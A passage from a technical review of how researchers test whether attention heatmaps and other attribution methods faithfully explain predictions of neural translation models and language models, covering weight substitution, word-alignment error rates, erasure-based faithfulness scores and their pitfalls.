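The researchers also trained models to concentrate their attention on fewer words. The attention did become more concentrated, which makes a heatmap easier to read, but the faithfulness scores stayed the same or fell.

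### What a preserved word shows

Moradi and colleagues attribute the high rate for function words to the decoder's use of the words it has already written. After "a little", for example, the word "bit" is likely whatever the German source sentence is. But the heatmap for a predictable word isn't necessarily misleading, because the weights can accurately describe how the model mixed the source vectors even if the mixture had little influence. Because the weights always sum to one, though, a reader can't tell from them that the source hardly mattered.

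Some transformers can ignore the source sentence by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that their German–English model often put its cross-attention on the source's end marker or final punctuation mark when the preceding target words largely determined the next one. In each of five training runs, one of those two tokens had a value vector close to zero. The model gave over half its attention to these tokens for 49% of prepositions and similar words, but only 7% of numbers. Such a heatmap can show that the source played little part, but a reader who doesn't know about the near-zero vector will think that a full stop produced a word like "of".

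The pattern also doesn't exactly match the division between function and content words. The figure was 24% for nouns and only 9% for determiners such as "the", although "the" was among the words that survived most often in the recurrent model.

#### Common words as default guesses

A preserved word may also be one that the altered model would write anywhere. When Moradi and colleagues set all the attention weights to zero, every preserved word was a comma. They took this as a sign that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention. But a decoder that wrote a comma at every step when the source was missing would produce the same figures. The translations contain 8,582 commas, which are 9% of the function words, so this decoder would preserve 9% of function words and 0% of content words.

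These can be told apart by counting how often the altered model writes a comma where the original wrote something else. The same check would help with "the", which remained unchanged in 82% of cases. Neither paper reports this count.

There is evidence that models deprived of information fall back on common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained probe to estimate what language models would predict at each layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, which has gathered little context, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

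In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual input to six sign language translation systems with noise. The systems still produced function words from the reference at 69% of their normal rate on a German dataset and 78% on a Chinese one, while content words fell to between 7% and 16% of their normal rate. Those function words cannot have come from the signing, but function words normally supply 37% of these systems' BLEU, so BLEU has a similar pooling problem.

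#### Changes that leave the top word in place

A preserved word may still have lost most of its probability. Vashishth and colleagues measured the total variation distance between predictions before and after shuffling the attention weights, and found much larger changes in translation than in single-text classification. Reporting the preservation rate with that distance, or with the fall in log-probability, would distinguish words that attention barely affects from words that are only narrowly preserved.

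*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports both kinds of score for neural networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Disturbing the stop that an attribution method ranked highest changed the decision at about 47% to 52% of steps. The designs differed more clearly in the average fall in log-probability, which was 6.00 to 6.37 for one type of encoder and 7.15 to 8.01 for the others. The study also ran the test on networks with random weights, a control that the translation tests lack. For the first type of encoder, trained networks changed their decisions only about 1.7 times as often as random ones, so part of the effect came from the network's design rather than its training.

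Rank can give yet another result. In one of Dangal and Shakya's experiments, adding commas at clause boundaries in the text given to LLaMA-3.2-3B moved the target word up by 3,294 places on average at a distance of 50 tokens, while its probability changed by around 0.00001. Checking only whether the top word changed would probably have missed both effects.

#### Unfamiliar weights and unequal changes

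Substituted attention may produce a context vector unlike any the decoder received in training, and that alone may change the output word. Moradi and colleagues suspected something similar when shuffling the weights preserved the fewest words, since shuffling often puts heavy weight on an arbitrary source word. In their 2019 paper, this problem made preserved words harder to find, so the preserved words they did find are stronger evidence. But their 2021 paper counted every changed word towards faithfulness, so any disruption from unfamiliar weights raised the score.

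The replacements may also change the attention more for some words than for others. If the original weights for "of" are already spread over the sentence, making them uniform changes little, while for "accessible" it may move most of the attention. The condition on shuffling doesn't prevent this, because swapping weights of 0.41 and 0.40 is enough to satisfy it. Part of the gap between function and content words could therefore come from how much their attention was changed. Comparing words whose attention had moved by a similar amount would show how large that part is.

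### Single-token tests on transformers

Moradi and colleagues did not test transformers in 2021 because different attention heads might differ in faithfulness. They expected larger models to score worse on their measure, since a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word from the preceding target words.

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, altered attention heads one at a time to test their effect on pronoun translation. The right German or French pronoun often depends on a noun in an earlier sentence. The researchers set a head's attention from the pronoun to a related word at 1% or 99%, and measured how often the model still ranked the correct translation above versions with a wrong pronoun. In a small English–German model, at least six cross-attention heads clearly attended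 from the German pronoun to the English one, but only two of them affected accuracy, one only slightly. The most influential head was in the decoder's self-attention, so a heatmap of cross-attention would not show it. Lowering that head's attention to the noun in the German text reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it increased accuracy by more than 5.

In large language models, most heads may be irrelevant to any given word. Lasnier and colleagues found that about 1% of heads play a considerable part in translation, across 20 language directions. Altering a random head would therefore usually leave the word unchanged, so a high preservation rate would mean little. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often the predicted token changes when selected heads are switched off and when the same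 number of random heads are. It also separates predictions that were originally right from those that were wrong, and for the wrong ones it records whether the new token is correct.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used a less artificial replacement than uniform or shuffled weights. They averaged each head's behaviour for the tokens involved over a large body of text, and substituted that average for what the head did in a particular passage. In three sizes of Pythia, replacing every head this way early in training left the loss on real text unchanged. Later, around the point where the models began to pick up patterns from the passage itself, the substitution began to raise the loss, by a growing amount. The replacement reflects what each head typically does, so the increase is less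 likely to come from unfamiliar weights, though replacing every head at once could still produce combinations the model never meets. The same substitution at a single step of translation would be a good test of whether a heatmap shows anything specific to the sentence.

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) also keeps the translation fixed, as Moradi and colleagues did, but measures the loss on each target token instead of counting changed words. It gives language models eight sentences of a translation and varies how much of the source they receive. Adding the missing source for the last five sentences lowered the loss on their Swahili translations by 0.62 to 0.69 nats per token in some models and 0.37 in another. A fall of 0.65 makes the correct token nearly twice as probable on average. For sentences whose source was already present, the loss changed by at most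 0.03, so the benefit did not come simply from having a longer input.

The researchers then left the full source in place, blocked attention to those five source sentences in the middle eight layers, and measured the rise in loss. Both effects are measured in the same unit, so we can compare blocking access to a text with removing it. But the loss is averaged over all target tokens, so it again pools function words with content words.

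## Comparing attention with word alignments

Most of the tests described so far change something in a model and measure the response. An older kind compares the unchanged model's heatmap with a word alignment, a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. "Accessible" translates "verfügbar", so by this standard a good heatmap for "accessible" has its largest weight on "verfügbar". Attention in transformers does badly on this test, yet Ferrando and Costa-jussà argued that the same weights largely explain the model's predictions.

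### Links, aligners and the alignment error rate

Human annotators link the words that correspond in a sentence pair. They mark a link as sure if it is unambiguous and as possible if a careful annotator might leave it out. Most of the German–English results below come from the same 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs, which have 10,534 links, 91% of them sure.

Automatic aligners estimate the links from large collections of translated text. The earliest, the IBM models of the early 1990s, estimate how likely each word in one language is to translate each word in the other. Suppose the whole collection is "das Haus / the house" and "das Buch / the book". The aligner first divides each English word equally between the two German words in its pair. It then uses those shares to recalculate the translation probabilities, giving "house" a probability of 1/4 as a translation of "das" and 1/2 as a translation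 of "Haus". In the next round it assigns two-thirds of "house" to "Haus", and further rounds increase that share. Two widely used tools, GIZA++ and fast_align, are based on these models.

Newer word aligners use the vectors of pretrained networks. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that one of them, SimAlign, is more accurate than earlier statistical and neural aligners. *TransAlign* (2025) uses the encoder of a translation model to align words.

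The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000. If $A$ is the set of links under test, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, with every sure link also counted in $P$, then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

Researchers usually turn attention into links by linking each output word to the source word with the largest weight. Suppose "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen" is translated as "we want to make this material accessible to everyone". The reference alignment has seven sure links, one for each English word except the two uses of "to", and two further possible links, from the first "to" to "machen" and from the second to "für". If attention gives the right link for every word except "accessible", which it links to "alle", then six of its nine links are sure and eight are either sure or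 possible. AER is $1 - (6 + 8)/(9 + 7)$, or 12.5%.

If the weights for both uses of "to" peak on a full stop instead, AER doubles to 25%. Leaving those two words unlinked would have given 14%, but the largest-weight rule links every word. The rule also treats a weight of 0.41, with the next largest at 0.40, the same as a weight of 0.95. This is hard to avoid because, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points out, people can't supply correct values for fractional weights.

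### Nouns and verbs in recurrent models

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared two recurrent German–English models, one of which also gave the decoder the result of its previous attention step. That model had an AER of 37%, against 60% for the simpler model and 31% for GIZA++. It also translated better (27.18 BLEU against 23.85), which might suggest that better-aligned attention improves translation.

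The breakdown by part of speech doesn't support such a simple rule. For numbers, 73% of the attention fell on the source words that annotators had linked to them, compared with 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. But the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, even though its attention for verbs was much further from the human links. Of the attention for verbs that fell outside those links, 16% went to adverbs and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can help determine the form of a verb.

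Ghader and Monz concluded that attention to these other words is necessary for translating verbs. Their evidence is a low correlation between alignment quality and prediction quality, which can't show that this attention is necessary. Verbs may also be easier to predict because the verb category probably includes auxiliaries such as "will", which a decoder can often guess from the preceding words.

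### Getting better alignments out of a transformer

In a transformer, AER depends heavily on which layer's attention is used. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that AER in a six-layer German–English model ranged from 54.0% in the fourth layer to 94.0% in the last. Even the fourth layer had a slightly higher AER than a table of how often words occur together in the training data (53.0%).

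They got better alignments from the same model with prediction difference, a form of erasure. It replaces one source word's vector with zeros and records how far the probability of the output word falls:

$$R(y_i, x_j) = p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) - p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x \text{ without } x_j).$$

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients instead of attention weights. They pointed out that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses a word, so two candidate words at the same step have the same weights even if they translate different source words. A gradient can be computed separately for each candidate. Their method multiplies the gradient by the source word's vector and averages the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. In a transformer, the averaging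 reduced the alignment error rate (AER) for German–English from 77.7% to 36.4%.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, kept attention but took account of the vectors it multiplies. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that a head passes on for source token $j$ before weighting, they ranked tokens by

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

instead of $\alpha_{ij}$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, whereas a weight of 0.15 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.30.

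The table compares the three methods with attention and fast_align. All figures are AER percentages for transformers, so lower is better.

| Study | Languages | Attention | Alternative | fast_align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | German–English | 54.0 | 42.8 | 26.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Chinese–English | 45.2 | 41.8 | 36.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | German–English | 53.4 | 36.4 | 28.4 |
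| Ding and colleagues | English–French | 48.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Romanian–English | 51.6 | 41.2 | 33.8 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | German–English | 47.7 | 41.4 | 28.4 |

Small differences in results between studies mean little, since the models differ. Ding and colleagues also used the last layer's attention, while the other two teams reported results from the best layer.

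AER can improve when each row of attention is matched to a different target word. While a decoder is predicting "student", the last word it has read is "a". Kobayashi and colleagues found that early layers attend to the source of the word just read and later layers to the source of the word about to be written. When they matched each row to the word just read, AER for the raw weights fell from 47.7% to 29.8%, close to fast_align. But a row matched this way shows where the previous word came from, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà rejected this matching for their analysis because it is less informative about how the source influences the next word.

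The sign of the gradient raises a similar problem. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the German word "nur" ("only") has no counterpart in the English reference but strongly lowered the probability of "should". A method that ignores the sign ranks "nur" as important for "should", which counts as an alignment error. Keeping the sign avoids the error, but "nur" still matters to someone who wants to know what influenced the model.

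### Attention on the full stop

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a German–English transformer and examined the errors in its best layer. Words whose largest weight fell on the source's end marker or final punctuation accounted for 60.6% of them. One of those tokens, as the last section described, has a value vector close to zero. A decoder layer adds the attention output to its own state,

$$s_t + \sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j,$$

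so when most of the weight is on a vector near zero, little from the source enters the sum and the words already written dominate the prediction.

To check this, they measured how much each prediction depended on the two contexts. They added a little random noise to the source vectors, left the target words unchanged, and recorded the variance in the probability of the next reference word. Then they did the reverse. In their main example, the German greeting "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" corresponds to "ladies and gentlemen". The word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding English words, especially "ladies", and its attention was mostly on the final tokens.

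The same row of weights therefore fails under AER but passes the noise test. AER compares the weights with the source word a person would link to "gentlemen", which is "Kollegen", so a peak on a full stop is an error. The noise test measures how much the model depended on the source at that step. The full stop contributes nothing, so a peak there correctly indicates that the model depended on the source very little.

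Changing how alignments are extracted from attention can lower the alignment error rate (AER) but hide when the model relied little on the source sentence. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero before choosing the largest, AER fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the remaining weights often pointed to the right word. But the new alignment links "gentlemen" to a source word just as it links a number, so a reader can no longer tell that the model produced "gentlemen" mostly by continuing an English phrase.

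The claim in the paper's title that attention weights "largely explain model predictions" is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers compared attention with the noise measurements in detail for only one sentence, and their results for the whole test set are mainly counts of errors and parts of speech. They didn't alter the attention weights to see whether the predictions changed. Their results are good evidence that heavy attention on a near-zero vector means the source contributed little, but they don't show that a peak on an ordinary word identifies the word the model used.

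### What a human alignment can and cannot test

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between matching human understanding and matching the model's behaviour. It treats AER as a measure of the first, which this report calls plausibility. Annotators link words by meaning, without any knowledge of the model. AER also can't assess the explanation of an output word that has no counterpart in the source.

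A model may also be right to use words that no annotator would link. Li and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Chinese sentence about the navigator Zheng He. The character for "He" usually means "and", but the model correctly translated it as a name, helped by the surname it had just written. In the same sentence, the English article "a" has no Chinese counterpart and depended mostly on the preceding "is". About 30% of output words depended more on an earlier output word than on any source word. For these words, prediction difference had an AER of 65.2% in German–English, compared with 33.9% for the rest. Fast_align, which does not use the translation model, also did worse on them (38.5% against 22.6%), so some of the gap comes from words that are hard to align.

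An alignment also cannot show why a translation is wrong. In an example from Moradi and colleagues, the model's translation includes "north america", but no word in the German source corresponds to "america". Most studies avoid such cases by teacher forcing the reference translation, which means they explain words that the model might not have chosen.

Testing on reference translations rather than the model's own translations can reverse the ranking of two methods. On Chinese–English references, fast_align had a lower alignment error rate than prediction difference (36.6% against 41.8%). When Li and colleagues aligned 200 of the model's own translations by hand, prediction difference had the lower error rate (20.4% against 25.2%). The error rates can't be compared across the two tests because the target sentences differ.

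Alignment errors tend to accompany translation errors, which is a reason to keep alignment tests. With teacher forcing in German–English, the model's top choice differed from the reference word 23.6% of the time when prediction difference had found the right link and 35.6% of the time when it hadn't. The gap was larger for words that depended mainly on the source. However, a difficult sentence could cause both kinds of error, and the model usually chose the reference word even when the link was wrong.

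Alignment is most useful where the relevant source word is nearly certain, as with numbers, names and the copying tasks in Pruthi and colleagues' study. If the heatmap for a number peaks on some other word, the mismatch needs explaining, though the explanation may be that the encoder moved the information. Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using alignment as a benchmark for gradient methods because it is too ambiguous, and suggested simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

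### Alignment in large language models

Work on language models has moved from averaged heatmaps to individual heads. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some heads concentrate on source words, others attend to cues such as the name of the target language, and others attend mainly to neighbouring tokens. Averaging these heads hides much of the alignment. In Fuxa and Macháček's simultaneous translation system, the eight selected heads of Gemma-4 put their largest source weight on the right word for 90.4% of aligned tokens in English–German, compared with 68.5% for all 336 heads together. For English–Chinese, the figures were 93.5% and 65.8%. This score leaves out unaligned words, so it can't be converted into an AER.

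The better alignment barely affected translation quality. In a separate English–German run, the score on the learned metric XCOMET-XL was 0.879 with the eight heads and 0.885 with all of them, while using only the eight reduced the delay by about a tenth of a second. The system uses these weights only to decide how much of a draft translation to release before more speech arrives. Alignment is the right test for that purpose, because the decision depends on whether the system has received the corresponding source word, whatever else the model used.

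Language models now supply many of the reference alignments too, as GPT-5-mini did for Fuxa and Macháček. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a person fluent in English and Chinese checked one such aligner. It had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.67, which means a third of its links were wrong. Replacing it with another language model changed only two of the 50 heads selected for Chinese and none for English. The selection is therefore stable, although two language models could share the same mistakes. Dedicated aligners can be much more accurate, at least on standard test sets. *OmniAlign* (2026) has an AER of 8.5% on Chinese–English, rising to 12.6% when 50 examples are joined into one long text.

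Attribution methods can also measure the source's total contribution. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) applied AttnLRP, which assigns each input token a share of the output score, to 4,000 translations by Qwen 2.5 72B. The source tokens always contributed most, even though the prompt also contained instructions and worked examples. Fuxa and Macháček's selected heads gave the source only a small share of their attention. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differ, but a small share of attention apparently doesn't have to mean a small contribution.

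## Removing input words and measuring the effect

A word alignment can show that "accessible" translates "verfügbar", but not that the model needed "verfügbar" to produce "accessible". An experimenter can test this by deleting "verfügbar" from the source sentence and measuring how the output changes. The test leaves the network and its attention layer intact, and it works with any attribution method, so researchers can use it to compare attention directly with gradients and other methods.

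### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which DeYoung and colleagues gathered text tasks with human-marked passages that support each answer. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and $p(\hat y \mid x)$ the probability of the model's original output. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r),$$

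where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those tokens. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an explanation picks out "awful" and "boring". If the probability falls to 0.30 without the two words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with only the two words, sufficiency is 0.05. Both results favour the explanation, since a good one has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

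Both scores depend on how many tokens the experimenter removes. The area over the perturbation curve, which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2016, averages over several amounts. In DeYoung and colleagues' version, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes it, the amounts are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r_k)\big].$$

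If the five removals lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, the area, which is their average, is 0.274. Removing words in a random order might lower it by 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.35, which gives an area of 0.108. The average suits long texts better than short ones. In an 18-word sentence, 5% is less than one word and 10% is less than two, so the first three removals may differ by only one word.

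### Deleting source words in translation

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, applied the idea to translation. They perturbed up to five important words in each source sentence, had the model translate the result, and treated a larger fall in BLEU as evidence of a better ranking. Their main method was integrated gradients, summed over all the output words to give each source word a single score. They compared it with cross-attention from the transformer's last layer, word frequency in the training data, randomly chosen content words, and words chosen entirely at random.

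In tests on Chinese-to-English translation, researchers perturbed input words by deleting them, replacing their vectors with zeros, or swapping them for other words of the same part of speech. With all three methods, BLEU fell most when the words were chosen by integrated gradients. Perturbing five of these words lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than perturbing five random words. Choosing words by attention also lowered BLEU more than random choice, but the drop was smaller than with integrated gradients by about a point or more. Choosing words by frequency or choosing content words lowered BLEU only slightly more than random choice.

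The comparison was repeated with the zeroed vectors for English–French and English–Japanese, in both directions, and for English-to-Chinese. Integrated gradients came first and random choice last every time. Zeroing the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest cut the transformer's BLEU roughly in half. On Chinese-to-English, BLEU fell by 55% for the transformer and 64% for a recurrent model.

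Most of the 55% fall in BLEU might also have happened if random words had been removed. The transformer scored 23.57 BLEU on a sample of 500 Chinese sentences. If it scored similarly on the full test set, a 55% fall is about 13 points, and removing random words could account for up to 9 of them. The choice of words matters, but the 55% figure may greatly overstate how much.

BLEU also gives more weight to source words that translate into several English words. Removing a source word that becomes three English words takes three tokens out of the translation, so it lowers BLEU more than removing a word with a single counterpart. He and colleagues expected such words to matter more for this reason. In Chinese-to-English, words with two or more English counterparts made up 8.7% of the source, but integrated gradients assigned them 14.6% of the importance. A method that simply ranked these words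 highly would do well on the test.

The result for attention applies only to one way of summarizing the weights. For each source word, He and colleagues took the largest attention weight it received at any output step in the last layer, where Li and colleagues had found the worst alignments. A middle layer might have done better.

They also tried zeroing one word at a time and ranking words by the resulting change in BLEU. As expected, this method found the most damaging single word better than integrated gradients did, because it uses the test score itself. It did worse than integrated gradients with two or more words, perhaps because zeroing one word at a time misses words that carry the same information.

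One of their experiments tested the importance scores without removing any words. Annotators marked 553 Chinese words that the model had failed to translate properly, and the researchers checked whether each method gave those words low importance. Treating the lowest-ranked 15% of words as predicted errors gave an F1 of 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.192 for the one-word test and 0.119 for attention. None of the methods is accurate enough to rely on, but their order supports the finding that integrated gradients outperform last-layer attention.

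### Importance or damage?

The main objection to removal tests, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that an altered input may be unlike the training data. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) applies this objection to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the running example, deleting "verfügbar" leaves a clause that still reads as German, "und wir wollen dieses material für alle machen", but deleting "machen" removes the main verb. If deleting "machen" disrupts the translation more, the word may have carried more information, or the model may just translate broken sentences badly.

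A random baseline helps only if removing random words breaks the grammar as often as removing the chosen ones. If an explanation picks verbs, removing them will break the grammar more often than removing a random selection full of articles and commas. Swapping words for others of the same part of speech keeps the grammar intact, and in He and colleagues' experiments it had the weakest effect of the three perturbations. That fits the suspicion that deletion itself adds damage. But a substitute also introduces a new meaning. If "blau" ("blue") replaces "verfügbar", the translation may go wrong because of the new word rather than the loss of the old one.

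Damaging a sentence by removing words raises both scores, but higher comprehensiveness makes an explanation look better, while higher sufficiency makes it look worse. The objection probably applies more to sufficiency, because a sentence cut to a tenth of its words is stranger than one missing a tenth.

### Retraining, and training with gaps

One reply is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The experimenter masks the highest-ranked share of every example, trains a new model on the masked data and measures how far its performance falls. The new model has seen masked text throughout training, so unfamiliarity with it no longer explains the fall.

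Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing seven explanation methods and a random baseline at five levels of masking, with five runs each, requires 200 trained models. Retraining also means that ROAR measures how much information about the task the removed words held, which can differ from what the original model used. Suppose every negative review contains both "awful" and "boring", and the original model uses only "awful". A faithful explanation ranks "awful" first, but a model retrained without that word can learn to use "boring" and perform just as well. The test would then count the faithful explanation as a failure.

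A related method, FRESH, keeps the selected words instead of removing them. As *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) describes it, one model reads the full text and scores the tokens, and a second classifier is trained only on the selected tokens. The second classifier can rely entirely on these tokens, but the first model's choice of tokens may reveal the label. For example, if the first model's explanations picked commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, the second classifier could reach perfect accuracy from punctuation.

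Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that learns by restoring masked tokens. The share of tokens masked in training ranges from none to all. The model therefore has a learned representation of "no information at this position", and masking a word during a test gives it a familiar kind of input.

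Random masking may still rarely produce the exact pattern needed to test an explanation, with every informative word removed and the rest left in place. The method also explains only models trained this way. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance, because Steerling-8B differs from those models in other ways, including a built-in layer of human-readable concepts.

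### Soft perturbation

A third reply leaves the model unchanged and removes only part of each token's vector. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) bases the amount removed on the token's importance. If token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each number in its vector with probability $s_i$ and sets the others to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps each number with probability $1 - s_i$. Both tests therefore use every token's score, whereas hard removal treats all tokens above the cut-off alike.

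Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions of each metric by counting how often a real explanation scored better than a random one. They used BERT and two related models on four classification datasets. On comprehensiveness, the real explanation scored better 39.4% of the time with the hard version and 52.9% with the soft version. On sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%.

The soft scores did better, but even the best of the four scores picked the real explanation barely more than half the time, which is about what random choice would achieve. Ties may account for part of the shortfall, since both scores treat any rise in probability as no change and a tie doesn't count as a preference. The comparison also assumes that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one, which is often what a tester wants to find out.

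Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft scores to text generation. They found that almost any disturbance cut the probability of a particular next token to nearly zero, so the fall was much the same whichever words had gone. They therefore measured the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions before and after. If $D_0$ is the distance when every input vector is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when the test keeps the important parts, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when it removes them, then

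$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. A higher score is better for both, whereas a lower score is better for sufficiency as DeYoung and colleagues defined it. If blanking the whole input gives a distance of 0.8 and keeping the important parts gives 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75.

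The researchers tested six language models from the GPT and OPT families, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the prompt leads the model towards a particular word, such as "Tokyo" after a mention of Japan. In the second, the model has to explain why a character in a story did something, and in the third it continues a biography. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the score of a random explanation, so zero means no better than random. Attention weights are averaged over all layers and heads. ReAGent, their own method, replaces random sets of words and records how far the probability of the next token falls.

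| Score | Method | Related word | Why-question | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | Attention | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| | ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 |
| Soft-NS | Attention | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| | ReAGent | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Attention scores well on comprehensiveness for two tasks but close to random on sufficiency. ReAGent scores best in every comparison, but it calculates word importance by changing the input, much as the test does, which may favor it.

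Its largest lead, 5.40, is suspicious. If the logarithm is natural, its score was more than 200 times the random explanation's. A Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the random explanation must typically have moved the model's predictions by less than 0.005. It can hardly have removed anything that mattered, so the methods may not have been removing comparable amounts.

### Explanations that keep more words

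Huang and Chan showed that a method can do better on both the soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness tests by giving words higher scores overall. In the sufficiency test, the expected share of words kept is the average of the scores, so higher scores keep more of the text. In the comprehensiveness test, higher scores remove more of it.

For example, suppose the input has four words and the model's prediction depends only on the first. For simplicity, assume the test keeps or blanks whole words, as in Huang and Chan's formulas. The prediction doesn't change if the test keeps the first word, and is as bad as with a blank input otherwise. On average, Soft-NS then equals the probability of keeping the first word.

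| Explanation | Scores for the four words | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NS with 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

C gives every word the same score, so it explains nothing, yet it does best on the uncorrected test. A and B rank the words identically, and B does better than A only because its scores are larger. Soft-NC, which here is the probability of removing the first word, gives the same three results.

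The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For a target of 40%, A needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores into B's. B's scores already average 0.4, and C needs an $\alpha$ of about 17.9, which brings all its scores down to 0.4. A and B, the informative explanations, now tie, and C comes last. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single target.

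In their tests on IMDB film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of words kept before correction varied widely. Attention kept 17 words on average, the gradient methods 18 to 21, and random scores 80. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, kept 62. Grad-ELLM and random scores also had by far the highest sufficiency, at 0.138 and 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention. Attention weights that sum to one would keep only one word, so the weights were apparently rescaled before the test. The scale of the scores can therefore decide how well an explanation does, even though it isn't part of the explanation.

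In the May 2026 version of the paper, the correction moved raw attention from near the bottom of the ranking to the top on these reviews. It ranked lower across all five datasets, which cover sentiment, factual questions, stories and biographies.

| Test | Rank of raw attention, sufficiency | Rank of raw attention, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama 8B, uncorrected | 7th of 8 | joint last of 8 |
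| IMDB, Llama 8B, corrected | 1st of 9 | 2nd of 9 |
| Five datasets, Llama 8B, corrected | 6th of 9 | 7th of 9 |
| Five datasets, Mistral 7B, corrected | 4th of 9 | 4th of 9 |
| Five datasets, Llama 70B, corrected | 1st of 8 | 2nd of 8 |

The first two rows cover the same model and the same reviews, so attention's poor result without the correction is not evidence that it picks the wrong words. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the differences in rank reflect small margins in score. On sufficiency, attention averaged 0.619, the other real methods averaged 0.590 to 0.603, and random scores averaged 0.510.

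The corrected test also has problems. In an earlier version of the paper, which averaged 3 random samples per measurement instead of the later version's 15, Grad-ELLM ranked first on both metrics for IMDB, random scores second and attention third. With Mistral, random scores had the highest average comprehensiveness. Even in the later results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores beat three gradient methods on comprehensiveness.

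Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral relies on many words, so removing scattered words disrupts it more. Scattered gaps may also simply damage a text more than the loss of one phrase, which would be the original objection again. Removing the same number of words doesn't ensure equal damage, and a half-erased vector is no closer to what the model saw in training than a missing word is.

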